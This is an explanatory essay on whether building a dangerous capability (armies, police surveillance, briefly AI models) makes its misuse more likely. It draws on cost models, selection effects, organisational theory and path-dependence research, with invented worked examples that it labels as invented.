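# Whether building a dangerous capability makes its misuse more likely

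## What the question means and why it is hard to answer

Governments, police forces and companies often build the means to do harm for reasons they consider good. A country raises an army to repel an invasion, and a police force buys interception equipment to catch kidnappers. Critics have long argued that having the means makes harmful use more likely, whatever the builder intended. They have made this argument about standing armies and secret invasion plans, and more recently about the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

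The criticism conflates two claims. The first is that actors who have built a capability use force more often than those who have not, and the second is that building it causes them to. Builders could easily use force more often even if building had no effect on them, because people who already intend to fight have the most reason to arm.

### Capability, preparation, use and misuse

A capability is a standing means of carrying out a kind of operation, such as equipment, trained people, plans, or an AI model that can do the work. Preparation is building a capability, or drawing up a plan, before anyone has decided to act. Use is carrying out the operation, with or without authorisation. Misuse is use that is unlawful or that falls outside the purpose for which somebody approved the capability.

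Being able to act is different from wanting to act. *On Will and War* (Ollivant, 2019) describes a traditional view in security studies that action needs both "opportunity" and "willingness". A capability clearly supplies opportunity. The dispute is about whether people who are already willing to cause harm would cause more of it with the capability than without it, and whether the capability also changes how willing people are.

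The difference between use and misuse matters most in war, where large-scale killing can be lawful. The International Court of Justice (1996) set out the rules in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence, but it recognises a right of self-defence after an armed attack and allows the Security Council to take military enforcement measures. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. Anyone who fights must also follow the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians, among other things.

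A country that builds an army for its defence and uses it only to repel an invasion has used its capability without misusing it. If the same army crosses the border a year later to take a province, that is misuse. A count of wars includes both kinds of event, so a finding that well-armed states fight more does not by itself show that they misuse their armies more.

Even lawyers sometimes cannot tell use from misuse. The judges of the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the United Nations' summary of their opinion, reports that this part passed by seven votes to seven, on the President's casting vote.

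The Court also considered the view of some states that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. It accepted that possession may justify inferring that a state is prepared to use them. But it said that whether a state may lawfully declare itself ready to use force depends on whether that use of force would be lawful. For example, a state may not threaten force to gain territory, because it may not take territory by force.

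"Use" also leaves open who the user is. There are at least four candidates:

- The builder's own leaders, who approved the capability and can order its use.
- An insider, meaning a person with authorised access who uses it for an unauthorised end. A police analyst who looks up a former partner in a surveillance database is an insider.
- A thief or a customer, who steals, copies or buys the capability from outside.
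- A later government or owner, who inherits it along with the rest of the organisation and never agreed to the builder's purposes.

A builder can be quite right about its own restraint and still be wrong about the other three.

### Why having the means changes the choice

The simplest argument that building a capability makes its use more likely doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose we measure money, lives, political trouble and the risk of failure on a single scale, and that building the capability carries a burden of 80 and each operation adds 20. An actor that hasn't built it would do so for a single operation only if that operation were worth more than 100. Once the capability exists, the 80 can't be recovered, so any operation worth more than 20 is worth carrying out.

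Suppose an actor faces a building cost B, an execution cost E and an occasion worth v. Before building the capability, the actor will act only if v > B + E, but afterwards it will act if v > E. Having the capability therefore changes the decision when v is between E and B + E. If B is 80 and E is 20, the actor passes up an occasion worth 50 before building and acts on it afterwards. Its aims and judgement are the same, but only the execution cost remains.

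A remark from 1993 illustrates how having a capability may encourage its use. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025) recounts a debate about intervention in Bosnia between Madeleine Albright, later US Secretary of State, and a sceptical Colin Powell. Albright asked him what the point was of "having this superb military" if the United States could not use it. The United States had already paid for that military. But Albright wanted to intervene, and we cannot tell from the anecdote whether she would have wanted it less if the military had been smaller.

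Preparation can also raise the gain from acting, as well as taking the building cost out of the decision. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev works this out in a formal model of two states in a dispute over territory. Each state chooses how much to mobilise and pays at once. In the end one of them has to attack or back down. As Slantchev (2005), in *Military coercion in interstate crises*, sets up the payoffs, a state that mobilised an amount m gets −m if it backs down. If it attacks, it gets

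p × v − c − m,

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of the territory and c is the cost of fighting. The m appears on both sides and cancels, so the state attacks whenever p × v is greater than c. That is the sunk-cost point again. But p depends on m too. If striking first brings no advantage, p is the state's own mobilisation divided by the total for both sides.

In an invented example, the territory is worth 0.6, fighting costs 0.2, and the opponent has mobilised 0.3. A state that mobilises 0.1 would win a quarter of the time, so its expected gain of 0.15 is less than the cost of fighting, and it backs down. If it mobilises 0.3, it would win half the time, its expected gain rises to 0.30, and it fights. This is why Slantchev describes mobilisation as tying a state's hands as well as costing it money.

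The other three users don't pay the 80 to build the capability. An insider faces only the cost of execution and whatever punishment she expects. A thief who can steal the capability for 30 must also cover the cost of execution, so misuse has to be worth more than 50 to him. A new government inherits the capability for the cost of upkeep.

### Deterrence pulls the other way

All this assumes a fixed number of occasions, but a capability may reduce that number through deterrence, which means preventing an opponent's action by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain. The International Court of Justice described nuclear deterrence as an attempt to discourage aggression by demonstrating that it will serve no purpose, and observed that the policy works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible. Even a builder who wants the capability to go unused therefore has to convince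 others that they would use it.

The model alone does not settle whether more or fewer actors would act once they have the capability. Suppose a hundred actors each meet one occasion, and each acts if the occasion is worth more than 100 without the capability, or more than 20 with it. If ten of the occasions are worth more than 100 and fifty are worth more than 20, ten actors act without the capability and fifty act with it. Deterrence would have to remove four in every five occasions, across the whole range of values, to bring the number back to ten. With other numbers, less deterrence would be needed, and it could leave the world more peaceful than before.

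The answer depends largely on who creates the occasions for using the capability. A state's weapons can deter a neighbour from invading, but they cannot deter the state itself from seizing a weak neighbour's port. The type of capability matters for the same reason. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that strong defences discourage even aggressive states from attacking, while easy conquest tempts even "quite benign powers". Fortifications deter attackers without making it much easier for the builder to attack. A force built for attack may also deter, but it makes conquest easier. States cannot always choose the safer kind because, as Van Evera concedes, they may need offensive forces to defend allies.

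James Fearon, another political scientist, has objected that easy conquest might make states more careful, because war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that the historical record contains very few policymakers who reasoned this way. That reply is fair but limited, because leaders can be cautious without recording their reasons.

Formal work on crises also gives mixed results. In Slantchev's model, peace may involve more arms than war does, so a high level of armament is not in itself a sign of coming violence. But *Military Mobilization and Commitment Problems* (Tarar 2013) shows how mobilising can cause a war that neither side's uncertainty explains. In a simple version where both sides know everything relevant, they fight exactly when mobilisation would shift power by more than the bargaining surplus (roughly what the two would together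 save by settling), because the side about to become weaker then has a reason to fight at once.

### Anticipation

In the choice model, a far-sighted actor deciding whether to build a capability considers all the occasions on which it expects to use it. If it expects three occasions worth 50 each, it would gain 30 from each after execution costs, or 90 in all, which is more than the 80 it must spend on building. So it builds the capability and later uses it three times. An observer would see the uses follow the building, even though the actor built the capability because it expected to use it.

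Anticipation occurs when an actor builds a capability because it already expects to use it, so one intention produces both the building and the use. In *A Very Sharp Sword*, Fordham (2004) identifies anticipation as the complication in testing whether better military capabilities make force more attractive.

An invented example shows how much anticipation alone can mislead. In it, 100 governments can each choose to build long-range missiles, and those without missiles can still attack by other means. Twenty of the governments are hostile, and of these 75% build the missiles and 40% attack somebody. The other 80 are peaceful, and of these 25% build the missiles and 5% attack somebody. Within each group, building the missiles does not change the chance that a government attacks.

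| | Builders | Builders that attack | Non-builders | Non-builders that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile governments | 15 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 80 peaceful governments | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| All 100 | 35 | 7 (20%) | 65 | 5 (7.7%) |

Builders attack more than two and a half times as often as other governments, although the missiles caused none of the attacks. The whole gap exists because 15 of the 35 builders are hostile, compared with only 5 of the 65 other governments.

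Comparing builders with non-builders can also understate the danger. If most builders are frightened governments that want to be left alone, builders as a group will look peaceful, even if having the weapons makes each of them somewhat more likely to attack.

Leaders may build a capability because they already intend to misuse it, which makes it hard to tell whether building it made misuse more likely. This problem applies mainly to the builder's own leaders. An insider, a thief or a successor government usually had no part in the decision to build, so their intentions cannot explain why the capability exists. For them, the remaining question is whether they would have found some other means without it.

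### Selection effects

The other trap is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases studied were picked, or came about, in a way linked to the outcome. Writers on prepared operations tend to study the ones that went ahead, such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. They always find preparation, because operations of that size require it. In the table above, a historian who studied only the seven attacks by builders would find missiles in all seven but miss the 28 builders that never attacked.

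Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, explains that studying only the cases where an outcome occurred can show what those cases have in common, but not whether the cases without the outcome share it. In her example, scholars looked at fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments kept labour under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth.

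Geddes scored repression from 1 to 4 across a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% in the wider set, where the slope was slightly negative. Choosing cases by region had been almost as misleading as choosing them by growth, because East Asia was growing unusually fast. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since comparing two variables cannot do that, but the pattern that had persuaded people did not appear in the wider set.

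Selection can also occur before researchers choose which cases to study. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that it can arise whenever a historical case results from choices by people who also influence the outcome. In his example, challengers who would be deterred by a defender's evident resolve don't start international crises, so the challengers in crises are the ones who are hardest to deter. Within crises, deterrent threats therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are the most credible signals. Someone who judged armaments by their record in crises would miss the periods without crises, when the armaments may have had most of their effect.

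Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even a dataset of every country can mislead when the factor under study affects which countries survive to be in it. Arming, or failing to arm, could well be such a factor.

### What different kinds of evidence can do

Experiments deal with anticipation most directly. If a researcher randomly decides who gets a weapon or a plan, hostile participants cannot choose to be in the group that has it. The researcher also sees everyone who had the means but held back, which avoids selection on the outcome. However, participants spending an hour in a laboratory are in a very different situation from a cabinet or a general staff.

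Statistical studies of real states can include peaceful years and unused arsenals, so they avoid the worst of the selection problem. They rely on control variables to deal with anticipation. In the invented example, comparing hostile governments only with other hostile ones, and peaceful with peaceful, would eliminate the gap. But *Selection on Observables*, a chapter in an online methods textbook, points out that researchers can control only for what they can observe or measure, and governments hide hostility. Suppose a researcher's indicator identifies half of the hostile governments among both builders and non-builders. Among the governments it doesn't flag, builders still attack about 14.5% of the time and non-builders about 6.4%. The controls have narrowed the gap from about 12 percentage points to about 8, but the remaining gap is still spurious.

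The documents used in case histories can show something regressions cannot measure directly, which is whether leaders meant to act before they ordered the preparations or came round to the idea once the preparations existed. Case histories are weaker on selection, because historians need plans that nobody carried out. These are harder to find, since governments have little reason to publish them. Drawing cases at random doesn't help when there are only a few, because very small random samples can easily be unrepresentative, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. It is better to look deliberately for pairs of operations that reached a similar stage of readiness, where one went ahead and the other did not.

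## How organisations come to use what they have built

Some prepared operations are launched and others are shelved. Weighing the value of using a capability on a given occasion against what it takes to build and use it only partly explains the difference, because this treats the builder as one person who knows every option and what each is worth. In an army or a police force, different people maintain the equipment, write the plans and make the decisions. Researchers who study organisations have described several ways this division of work could lead to uses that nobody had in mind at the start. These bear on whether building a capability causes its misuse, because they would make use more likely even if the builder never expected to act.

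### Plans that set the menu

In 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, used the episode to compare three explanations of what governments do. In one, government action is the output of large organisations following set procedures.

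The reasoning is that getting thousands of people to act together is difficult, so an organisation rehearses procedures and combines them into what Allison calls programs, such as one for fighting an enemy unit. It can keep only a limited number of programs, so it prepares for a few standard situations, and it cannot change a program much once a crisis has begun. Leaders therefore choose among existing programs. China's leaders could send an army into Korea in 1950 only because they already had trained, equipped men and a way to get them there. Leaders can trim a program or combine it with another, but the established procedures determine most of what the soldiers do.

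*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) examines how detailed war plans narrow leaders' choices in a crisis. The usual example is the mobilisations of July 1914. Suppose a general staff has assigned every train to a single plan for mobilising against two neighbours. A prime minister who wants to mobilise against only one of them would need a new timetable, which the staff cannot write in a week, so she has to choose between the whole plan and nothing. If she prefers the whole plan to doing nothing, she will choose it, even though she would rather have mobilised against one neighbour.

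If she values the whole plan at −10 instead, the same missing option leads her to keep the peace. Something similar happened in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers were at first attracted to a quick air strike on the missile sites alone, but the Air Force could not guarantee that it would destroy every missile without an attack of at least 500 sorties. That was one of several reasons why they turned to the blockade. The Navy also had an invasion force nearby for a long-planned exercise in which Marines would liberate an island, and one argument for invading was that the ships could land the men in Cuba instead. The government prepared an invasion but kept it as a last resort.

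So a plan can limit what leaders choose from without making them choose force. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examines the internal logic of all three of Allison's models and concludes that they need substantial reformulation.

Routines may matter more to a successor than to the builder. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organisations learn from experience, Levitt and March (1988) observe that routines can survive high staff turnover, and that they pass on the lessons of past events without an account of the events themselves. An incoming minister can inherit a plan for a raid without learning why her predecessor thought it acceptable only in an emergency.

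### Solutions looking for problems

Allison's leaders begin with a problem and look for a way to deal with it. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, argued that organisations often start with a solution and then look for a problem it could solve. They drew on studies of universities, where people had inconsistent aims, didn't fully understand how the place worked, and took part in decisions only some of the time. They pictured a decision, such as a hiring or a contract, as a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution often exists before the problem does because it is "somebody's product". Their example is a computer, which they describe as "an answer actively looking for a question" and not something an organisation discovers when its payroll becomes difficult.

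The process might widen the use of a dangerous capability such as a police surveillance system. The members of the unit that maintains the system know it well and owe their jobs to it. When a string of bank robberies puts senior officers under pressure to decide something, members of the unit attend the meeting and offer the system. The senior officers accept because it is ready and they need a decision before the meeting ends. No one in the room set out to widen the system's use or compared it with other ways to respond to the robberies.

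Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer simulation of their theory. Each run lasts 20 periods and contains ten decisions, ten people and 20 problems. In every period, each person and each problem moves to the decision closest to completion among those open to them. A decision is made once the people working on it have put in enough effort to cover all the problems attached to it.

Under the moderate workload, each problem requires 2.2 units of effort. The ten people together supply 5.5 units a period, but the program multiplies this by 0.6, which represents the supply of solutions, leaving 3.3. A decision with three problems attached needs 6.6 units, so it takes everyone two periods. But if all three problems move to another decision before then, the first decision can be made without solving any of them. Cohen and colleagues call this "flight". They use "oversight" for when people complete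 a new decision quickly, before any problem has become attached to it, and "resolution" for when a decision solves the problems attached to it.

They ran 324 variations, changing the workload, the spread of effort, the rules about which people and problems could reach each decision, and the order in which decisions and problems arrived. On average, the simulated organisations completed nine of their ten decisions but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of decisions resolved any problem, falling to 26% where every problem could reach every decision and rising to 58% where each problem could reach only one. In hierarchical organisations, 86% of the important decisions that arrived early were made by flight or oversight.

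These results support the idea of solutions looking for problems less than they seem to, because the simulation contains no individual solutions. It represents all of them with the coefficient of 0.6. Cohen and colleagues explain that their verbal theory matches particular solutions to particular problems, but that they used a simpler assumption in the program. The simulation therefore has nothing that corresponds to a capability built before anyone has a use for it.

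Critics have found faults in the rest of the program too. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran it and found that the simulated people moved in lockstep, whereas the theory has them coming and going fluidly. They concluded that the theory and the simulation are incompatible. The program's rules may explain the lockstep, since staff who can all join any decision, and who all pick the one closest to completion, will tend to pick the same one. Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that his critics' attempt to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit. Inamizu, in *Garbage Can Code*, rebuilt the program and reported that it failed to detect the three styles of decision and sometimes completed decisions that nobody was working on.

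Other researchers have been more favourable to the model. In *The garbage can model of organizational choice* (2008), Fioretti and Lomi reconstructed it and found that its basic insights held over a wide range of conditions, although some of the original results might be artefacts of how Cohen and colleagues set it up. Their *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (2008) represented solutions as a separate class of objects, which any test of the idea about solutions would need. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi gave human subjects a version of the task and found that most followed a strategy consistent with the original model.

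This evidence comes from offices and simulated staff, so applying it to weapons or surveillance is a guess. Cohen and colleagues thought their description would fit part of almost any organisation some of the time, especially public bodies and universities. It probably fits a secret military programme badly, because few people know the programme exists and even fewer are allowed to propose using it. Such a programme is closer to the restricted arrangement in which 58% of the simulated decisions resolved a problem.

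### Spare capacity and practised skill

A unit may look for new uses for what it has built because it has spare time. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that unused resources give a company a continuing reason to expand. Companies have to acquire resources in lumps, such as a whole machine or a whole manager, so they nearly always have some capacity left over. Staff also need less time for a task once they have learnt it, which frees more capacity. Managers look for ways to use this capacity because the company is already paying for it and using it adds little cost.

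Suppose a police force sets up a team to intercept phones in kidnapping cases. The smallest workable team can handle 30 cases a month, but there are only 18 kidnappings. The force pays the salaries either way, so another 12 cases would cost it almost nothing, and an auditor may ask why the staff are idle. Intercepting the phones of burglars, or of officers who talk to journalists, starts to look like a sensible use of spare capacity.

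Penrose was writing about companies, though, which lose money on idle equipment. Governments pay for many capabilities as insurance and are content to leave them idle. Soldiers with spare time can also train or repair things. The pressure to use spare capacity should therefore be weak for a nuclear arsenal and much stronger for an interception team that works every week.

Use can also make further use cheaper. Levitt and March describe research on aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War, which found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the total number built rose. The relation was roughly

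Cₙ = C₁ / nᵃ,

where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the total cuts the cost by about a fifth, so the eighth airframe costs about half as much as the first. If operations followed the same curve, an execution cost of 20 would fall to about 10 by the eighth operation. An occasion worth 15, which the actor would once have passed up, would then be worth taking. Whether raids or wiretaps get cheaper at anything like this rate is another matter, since the studies measured factory work.

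Practice also distorts the comparison between methods. An organisation gets better at the procedures it uses while it is still learning which work best, so its results reflect practice as well as how good each procedure is. Levitt and March call it a "competency trap" when good results with an inferior procedure keep an organisation from gaining enough experience with a better one.

Suppose a police force has practised storming buildings for years but has rarely tried negotiating. When it storms a building, it ends the siege successfully 60% of the time, and when it negotiates, 40% of the time. With equal practice, negotiation would succeed 80% of the time. But each commander picks the method with the better record, so the force keeps storming buildings and never learns to negotiate well.

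An organisation is less likely to stay in the trap if the new procedure has much more potential than the old one, or if staff improve quickly once they start using it. An organisation that quickly learns which procedure to favour is more likely to be trapped, presumably because it gives up on the new one after a few clumsy attempts. Failure doesn't always help an organisation escape. Levitt and March note that advocates of a policy tend to blame its failures on a lack of vigour in pursuing it, which can lead to escalation of commitment, where an organisation puts more into a course of action because of what it has already put in.

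The trap explains why a commander facing a siege storms the building, but not why sieges would become more common. It also depends on repeated experience. Planners learn little about an invasion that nobody has carried out, except from exercises, and the people who run those exercises may also judge them.

### What armed services want

The people who maintain a capability have budgets and reputations to protect. In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) thinks armed services cause wars as a side effect of persuading others of their value. He rejects an old criticism of armies, that these interests make soldiers want war. Alexis de Tocqueville, for example, argued in 1835 that officers want promotion, which comes when an army grows, as it does in wartime. Van Evera finds no evidence that armed services benefit from war as organisations, or believe that they do.

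Armed services want money, autonomy and prestige, and civilians will give them more if they believe that force is necessary and effective. According to Van Evera, officers therefore tend to exaggerate the hostility of other states, the ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first, and to understate the losses a war would bring. They want civilians to buy force rather than use it, but the same claims are also an argument for going to war. In the earlier cost model, the claims raise a leader's estimate of what an occasion for using force is worth without changing its real value.

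Van Evera sees three ways this can lead to war. Civilians may believe what the officers tell them and start a war. The officers may come to believe it themselves after years of repeating it and begin to press for war, which he calls "blowback". Or they may persuade the government to adopt offensive doctrines and forces designed to strike first, which make war more likely even if nobody wants it. He expects the danger to be greatest where armed services have a lot of autonomy and live apart from the rest of society, and where civilians know little about military affairs. He thinks democracies are safer because people can challenge the officers' claims in public.

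He counts only two countries that have had the full-blown condition, Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II and imperial Japan, and concedes that the theory cannot explain most wars. He considers it important because we can learn so much from those two cases about the origins of the world wars.

Van Evera finds that officers are no more warlike than civilians, but only after setting aside the cases he attributes to blowback, in which officers come to believe their own propaganda. He excludes the German officers who pressed for war in 1905, 1909 and 1912 before they succeeded in 1914, and the Japanese officers who did the same repeatedly from 1894 onwards. Yet he says only that these officers "may well have imbibed" their own message. The strategist Bernard Brodie suggested instead that military careers attract people inclined to use force, which would explain the same cases without any propaganda.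 Deciding between the two explanations would require evidence of what the officers believed when they joined.

Van Evera calls his comparison of officers with civilians "back-of-the-envelope" and says nobody has done a worldwide survey. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had no complete survey either, judged that officers had been less warlike than civilians.

### When organisations hold back

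The same concern for the organisation can make officers reluctant to use what they have. Van Evera cites a tsarist Russian officer who complained that war "spoils the armies", and American naval officers who thought the Civil War had "ruined the navy". An admiral whose fleet took 20 years to build has good reason to keep it in harbour. In the Bosnia debate, Powell, a general, was more reluctant to use force than Albright, a civilian.

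Van Evera gives several more examples. German generals were more cautious than Nazi leaders before the Second World War, and Marshal Mannerheim tried to pull Finland's civilian leaders back from war in 1939. Italy's chief of staff advised Mussolini against war in 1940. The Soviet military leadership opposed the intervention in Afghanistan. War came anyway in all four cases. Reluctance among the people who maintain a capability evidently does not stop leaders who can order its use, or an enemy who attacks. But these examples may overstate how often such reluctance fails to prevent war, because historians have less reason to write about wars that generals quietly talked their governments out of.

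How much an organisation fears loss when it uses a capability should depend on what it could lose. A battleship can sink, while a wiretap takes little more than staff time and can be used again the next day. Using a secret method of breaking codes may reveal it, so its owners may save it for an occasion that never comes.

An organisation's culture can also rule out a tool it has. Levitt and March describe people in organisations as matching procedures to situations and doing what seems appropriate, more than calculating consequences. Officers who don't regard a weapon as a proper part of their work may not propose using it even when stocks are full, as the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued of poison gas in the Second World War. Restraint can also be routine. Police officers who have asked a judge for permission hundreds of times will notice when somebody tells them to skip that step.

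### Telling the explanations apart

All the explanations of use predict that organisations will tend to use what they have built, so counting uses cannot distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would have to look at dates, workloads and records of who proposed what. They would also have to consider the possibility that an organisation built a capability because it already expected to use it.

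| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans set the menu | Leaders wanted something milder, but the only workable plan was older than the crisis and went further | Leaders had several workable plans, or time to write a new one |
| Solutions looking for problems | The same people proposed the same operation for one unrelated problem after another | Officials compared several answers to the problem before anyone proposed the operation |
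| Spare capacity | New uses began when the original work declined and stopped when it recovered | New uses spread while staff were overloaded |
| Practised skill | Use rose with experience, and staff trained in another method preferred that one | Staff switched readily to methods they had never practised |
| Organisational interest | Officers asked for money and equipment, and civilians later repeated their claims in arguing for war | Civilians wanted war before the officers made those claims |
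| Anticipation | Leaders recorded an intention to act before they ordered the capability | The intention first appeared once the capability was ready |

The effects of existing plans and practised skill are hard to separate because both lead officials towards familiar actions. Comparing decisions by how much time leaders had may help. Leaders with only a week must work with the plans they have, but given a year they can order new ones. A practised method could keep its advantage throughout that year.

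Spare capacity also overlaps with the promotion of ready-made solutions, since people with little to do have time to attend meetings. To tell the two apart, a researcher could check whether a unit's members keep proposing new uses for the capability once their original work picks up again. If they stop, idleness probably explains the earlier proposals. If they continue even when overworked, they are more likely to be promoting the capability for its own sake.

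Anticipation is harder to rule out, because a government that already means to invade will also write a detailed plan, train for it and talk up the enemy's hostility. Changes that the builder didn't cause are therefore useful evidence. Suppose kidnappings fall because banks start freezing ransom payments, and the interception team starts taking burglary cases the following month. The police may have wanted to listen to burglars all along, but that wouldn't explain why they started just after kidnappings fell.

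## What path-dependence research says about options once built

An organisation that practises a method gets better at it, and then has more reason to choose it again. Economists and political scientists call this path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) reserves the term for processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because continuing becomes more attractive compared with switching. Some researchers use the term more loosely, to mean that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything.

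Path-dependence theory appeals to critics of dangerous capabilities because it seems to explain how a small, well-meant first step could lead to regular misuse. Whether the theory can explain this depends on what counts as a step.

### The Pólya urn

Pierson explains the idea with a mathematical model. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. After one red draw there are two reds and one black, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. After two reds it is 3/4. The chance that the first three draws are all red is therefore

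1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

which is twice the 1/8 that a fair coin would give. After those three reds, the next draw is red with probability 4/5.

Early draws matter most. The first red raises the chance of another from 50% to 67%, but a red drawn when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour raises it only to 50.5%. The proportion of reds therefore settles down, but nobody can predict where. After ten draws, every total from no reds to ten is equally likely, so the chance of drawing ten reds is 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

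The urn is as likely to settle between 45% and 55% red as between 90% and 100%, so it need not end up mostly one colour. One colour takes over only if the reinforcement is stronger. For example, if the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the chance of another red is 4/5 after one red draw and 16/17 after three, and eventually every draw is the same colour. Pierson notes that the standard urn is a special case, and thinks many social processes are probably closer to having just two possible endings.

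Drawing a black ball also makes later black draws more likely. If a red draw represents a government using force and a black draw represents it finding another way, then each peaceful settlement makes the next more likely. A capability left unused for years could become harder to use, as crews lose practice and officials get used to managing without it.

### Reinforcement or a fixed disposition

A run of uses can look like path dependence even when no use affects the next. For example, someone might pick one coin from a bag of bent coins, in which every chance of landing heads from 0 to 1 is equally common, and keep tossing it. The chance of three heads in a row is 1/4, and the chance of another head after that is 4/5, as in the urn. Any sequence of heads and tails is as likely as the matching sequence of draws from the urn. But tossing the coin doesn't change it, and a run of heads only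 gives us a better idea of which coin it is.

The coin is like a government that was aggressive from the start, and the urn is like one that becomes more ready to fight after each war. We cannot tell from a list of wars which kind of government fought them. Either kind could produce the persistence of conflict that the economists Benmelech and Monteiro report among states, which is the problem of anticipation again.

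Cases where outsiders forced the first use can show whether that use made later use more likely or only revealed that the builder was already inclined to it. If an urn holds one red ball and one of another color, adding a red ball by hand raises the chance of drawing red from 1/2 to 2/3, but placing a coin heads up on a table doesn't affect the next toss. A researcher could therefore look for first uses that the builder did not choose, such as a war that a government joined only because a treaty obliged it to, and check whether the government was more willing to fight afterwards.

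### Where the reinforcement comes from

The urn model assumes reinforcement without explaining it. The economist Brian Arthur, who studied how technologies win markets, identified four sources of reinforcement, and Pierson applies them to politics.

The first source is large set-up costs, which encourage people to concentrate on one option because the cost per use falls as they use it more. In the earlier example, where building costs 80 and each operation costs 20, one operation costs 100, but ten cost 28 each. The second is learning, since people who repeat a task get better at it and find improvements. The third is coordination, which matters when an option is worth more to each user because others have adopted it, as when several armies use the same ammunition. The fourth is expectations, which can be self-fulfilling. If young officers expect drones to replace piloted aircraft, the best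 of them will train on drones, which makes the replacement more likely.

Set-up costs are the weakest of these explanations for repeated use. They are a good reason to buy one system instead of two, but once a government has paid for the system, the tenth operation costs 20, the same as the first. Learning and coordination, by contrast, can make the next operation cheaper or more valuable than the last.

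Pierson thinks increasing returns are especially strong in politics. People with authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. Failures are harder to spot in politics than in business, where prices and profits give clearer signals. Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" decades away. A minister who closes a weapons programme faces angry workers and generals this year, while most of the benefit may come after she has left office.

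People who design laws and institutions often make them hard to reverse, partly to stop rivals from undoing them. This can protect a surveillance agency from a hostile successor government, but can equally protect a ban on torture or a rule that police must obtain a warrant.

### How organisations become locked in

Pierson's account is mostly about politics and whole economies. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) applies the idea to single organisations and divides the process into three stages.

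In the first stage, preformation, the organisation has a wide choice, although its history and culture already favour some options. One decision then happens to set off a self-reinforcing process. In the second stage, formation, a pattern of action becomes dominant and the alternatives get steadily less attractive, though people can still choose them. In the third stage, lock-in, the organisation keeps repeating the pattern even when something better is available.

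Suppose a police force buys a surveillance drone to search for missing hikers. At first the force could just as easily send a helicopter or volunteers. After a few successful searches, it trains more pilots, prosecutors learn to present the footage in court, and commanders start planning operations around the drone. Ten years later, the force has sold the helicopter and lost touch with the volunteers. A new chief who dislikes aerial surveillance finds her officers no longer know how to work without it.

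Sydow and colleagues name four mechanisms that can drive the second stage. Three are Arthur's learning, coordination and expectations. The fourth is complementarity, which replaces Arthur's set-up costs and means that two activities are worth more together than apart. The drone and number-plate recognition software, for example, are each more useful to a force that also has the other.

They depart from the economists' version in two other ways. The first step doesn't have to be small or accidental. The VHS video format, for example, beat Betamax after Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company, deliberately secured an agreement with the major Hollywood studios. Organisations can also be locked in to different degrees, because people can always vary how they carry out the pattern. The new police chief might forbid drone flights over demonstrations but be unable to get rid of the drones.

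A path can also shape an organisation's other practices. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) describe a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation where people worked extremely long hours. Recruitment, project pricing and meeting schedules had all come to depend on those hours, so shortening the working day would have meant changing those practices too.

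Escalation of commitment can look like path dependence from outside, because in both cases people persist with something that works badly. But according to Sydow and colleagues, escalation begins with a course of action that fails from the outset, and people continue it to justify themselves or save face. A path-dependent practice works well for a long time first, so early success doesn't guarantee that an organisation will be able to stop later. Sydow and colleagues also stress that most decisions and routines never lead to lock-in.

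### Possession, investment and use

The urn model shows how one draw makes another draw of the same kind more likely. Building a dangerous capability and using it are different kinds of step, so the model does not show that building the capability makes its use more likely.

Sydow and colleagues reject the idea that past investment is enough for path dependence, because every investment would then create it. Pierson makes a related point about "sunk costs", the economists' term for past spending that should not affect present choices. In path dependence, earlier choices do affect present ones because they continue to bring benefits. A missile sitting in its silo doesn't become cheaper or more effective to fire over time.

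The theory therefore gives good support to the claim that first use makes later use easier. A first operation trains the crew, reveals faults in the equipment and settles who must approve what. It may also create a legal or political precedent. All of this carries over to the second operation.

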